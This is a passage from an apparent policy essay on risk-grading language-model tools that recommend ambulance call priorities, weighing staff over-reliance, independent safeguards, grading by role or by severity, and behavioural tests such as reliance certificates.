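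The drawback is that a service with excellent checks gets the same grade as one whose staff accept recommendations without checking them. If designers get no credit for reducing f from 0.8 to 0.05, they may not try. Aviation partly avoids this by giving credit for independent instruments, and an ambulance service could earn similar credit for independent safeguards. A fixed rule could give top priority to any caller who reports that someone isn't breathing, whatever the model recommends, and a nurse could phone low-priority callers back within 20 minutes. With several such safeguards, the tool might fit category 3 and get index 2.

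**Only a measured f should earn credit.** The developer starts at index 1 and earns a lower grade by showing that call-takers catch errors. The tests must include enough realistic errors and be repeated regularly. This approach rewards checks that work. It suits ambulance services better than courts because crews measure the vital signs of the patients they reach, so the service can often find out which recommendations were wrong.

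None of the three follow rates in the example would earn even one step. The test is also hard to run safely. A hospital can plant a wrong dose and block it before it reaches the patient, but planting a low priority on a real cardiac arrest would delay the response by seconds even if a supervisor caught it immediately. The service would have to use simulated calls, in which staff may be more alert, or plant only priorities that are too high. Neither method reliably shows what staff do when the model underrates a real stroke during a night shift.

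A small service also couldn't run the trial alone. Spangler's trial took nearly four years and still recruited fewer cases than planned. Several services could share a trial, but their staff, workloads and procedures would have to be similar for one figure to apply to all of them.

The rating should depend on the tool's role in practice. If the call-taker interviews the caller and enters her own priority before seeing the model's, the tool is advisory and could get index 3, or 2 if she and other safeguards meet the stricter reading of the standard. If a voice assistant takes the call and she approves a summary in five seconds, the tool almost sets the priority itself and gets index 1. The service would regrade the tool after any change that could reduce checking, such as a staff cut or a new screen.

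This policy accounts for the possibility that a program that only advises in March will in effect make the decisions by August. The service can monitor for this change with records it already has. In the Swedish trial, the median time between comparing the patients and sending an ambulance was 202 seconds without the mark and 96 seconds with it. Such a drop may mean faster help or less thought, and a supervisor who saw it would have reason to find out which. The trial found no significant change over time in how often dispatchers followed the tool, so frequent regrading may not always be necessary.

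However, when the developer decides how much analysis to do, nobody yet knows how the service will use the tool. If the grade rises from 3 to 1 after a year, the missing analysis could take months. In the meantime, the service would have to switch the tool off, restrict it to quiet hours or accept the risk. Managers who expect this disruption will be reluctant to report that checks have become shorter. A developer who does the analysis for index 1 at the start avoids this delay. Grading by role therefore works better as a reason to withdraw credit than as a way to set the first grade.

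### Does a better average justify the lower grade?

Supporters of the discount can reply that patients are better off with the tool, even if call-takers believe its mistakes. At f = 0.5, the tool reduces wrong priorities from 3,000 a year to 1,980, and strict grading might delay that improvement.

Suppose the extra work for index 1 delays the tool by a year and cuts the model's error rate from 2% to 1%. During that year, call-takers assign 1,020 wrong priorities that the tool would have prevented. Afterwards the better model prevents about 490 more a year than the original, so it takes just over two years to make up for the delay. If the extra work doesn't improve the model, it never makes up for the delay. But if call-takers without the model got only 1% of priorities wrong, the version without the extra work would do harm from the first day at any of the three follow rates.

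The calculation supports allowing a tool when there is good evidence that it beats current practice, but not giving advisory tools a lower risk rating, which reduces the developer's work without requiring that evidence. A regulator could let the service use the tool under close monitoring while the developer finishes the analysis by a fixed date. That would keep most of the benefit and the stricter rating.

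A model might also improve the average by correcting hundreds of overrated sprains while missing ten more heart attacks than call-takers would. The comparison with unaided staff therefore has to count underrated emergencies separately.

Strict grading could also push people towards worse tools. If a small service can't afford the rated product, a call-taker may paste notes into a general chatbot that hasn't been tested for the job. This is a good argument for sharing the cost of testing between services and making the stricter requirements affordable, but a weaker one for a low grade, since a low grade would also cover products that nobody had tested on emergency calls.

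### When everything is high-risk

If regulators graded all advice by its worst possible effect, they might put almost everything in the top class. Engineers then could not tell which tools needed the most attention, and companies would treat the paperwork as routine. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) illustrates the burden. Its checklist for the AI Act covers, among many other things, how the design reduces automation bias, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether the system suspends itself when uncertainty passes a limit. An ambulance service that needed two people on each call would have to hire many more staff.

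Even if raters assume that people will believe a model's advice, and so don't give it a lower rating for only advising, they can still rate its uses differently according to how severe a mistake would be. An ambulance service might use language models to recommend priorities, translate what callers say, draft shift rotas and write press releases. A wrong priority or a mistranslated symptom could kill someone, while a bad rota would usually cause inconvenience and a bad press release embarrassment.

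The objection is harder to answer for a general assistant that staff can ask anything. Its worst credible use is always serious, so grading the whole product by that use would put every chatbot in the top class. Grading each use separately avoids this, as long as the service blocks ungraded uses rather than just forbidding them in the staff handbook. For example, the press office's version could block questions about patients.

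### Rigour for a model nobody can read

The Navy engineers' argument that full index 1 work is impossible for a learned model also applies to language models. If the required analysis can't be done, a strict grade may seem either to ban the model or to encourage useless documents.

Part of the system is still ordinary software. One program turns speech into text, another builds the model's instructions, and another converts the model's answer into a priority code. If the program that builds the instructions cuts transcripts after 500 words, the model may never receive a caller's mention of chest pain at the end. Code analysis can find that error, but index 3 doesn't require code analysis.

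Designers can also leave less to the model. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone triage system in which a language model chooses the relevant nursing guideline and answers its questions about the patient. The guideline then determines the result. In one test set, models asked directly for a priority rated up to 50% of cases too high. The system rated at most 2% too high and still rated few too low. The researchers work for a software company and tested their own product on intake notes, so the figures need independent confirmation. But a nurse using such a system can see that the model answered "no" to "Is the patient short of breath?" and ask the caller again, which is much easier than checking a paragraph of reasoning.

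For the model itself, developers can test behaviour. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" for single recommendations with no known right answer. Applied to an emergency call, its four kinds of test might work like this:

- Repeat the same transcript several times and see whether the priority changes.
- Change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options.
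- Add a plausible detail, such as that the patient has diabetes.
- Move to a related situation, such as a patient at work instead of at home.

A recommendation that fails either of the first two tests gets no support. One that changes only when the patient has diabetes gets conditional support, which could prompt the call-taker to ask about diabetes. Vardi and Sedoc tested the method on choices between two options, using models from three companies. Independent people tended to agree more with recommendations that had stronger certificates, even after accounting for how difficult the decision was.

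The certificate measures how stable a recommendation is, but a stable recommendation can still be wrong. A model that always rated chest pain in young women as anxiety could pass all four tests. To find that error, the developer would need recorded calls with known outcomes. Showing with 95% confidence that the model underrates fewer than one emergency in 1,000 would take about 3,000 recorded emergencies, none of them underrated. The developer would have to repeat this test for each new model or set of instructions.
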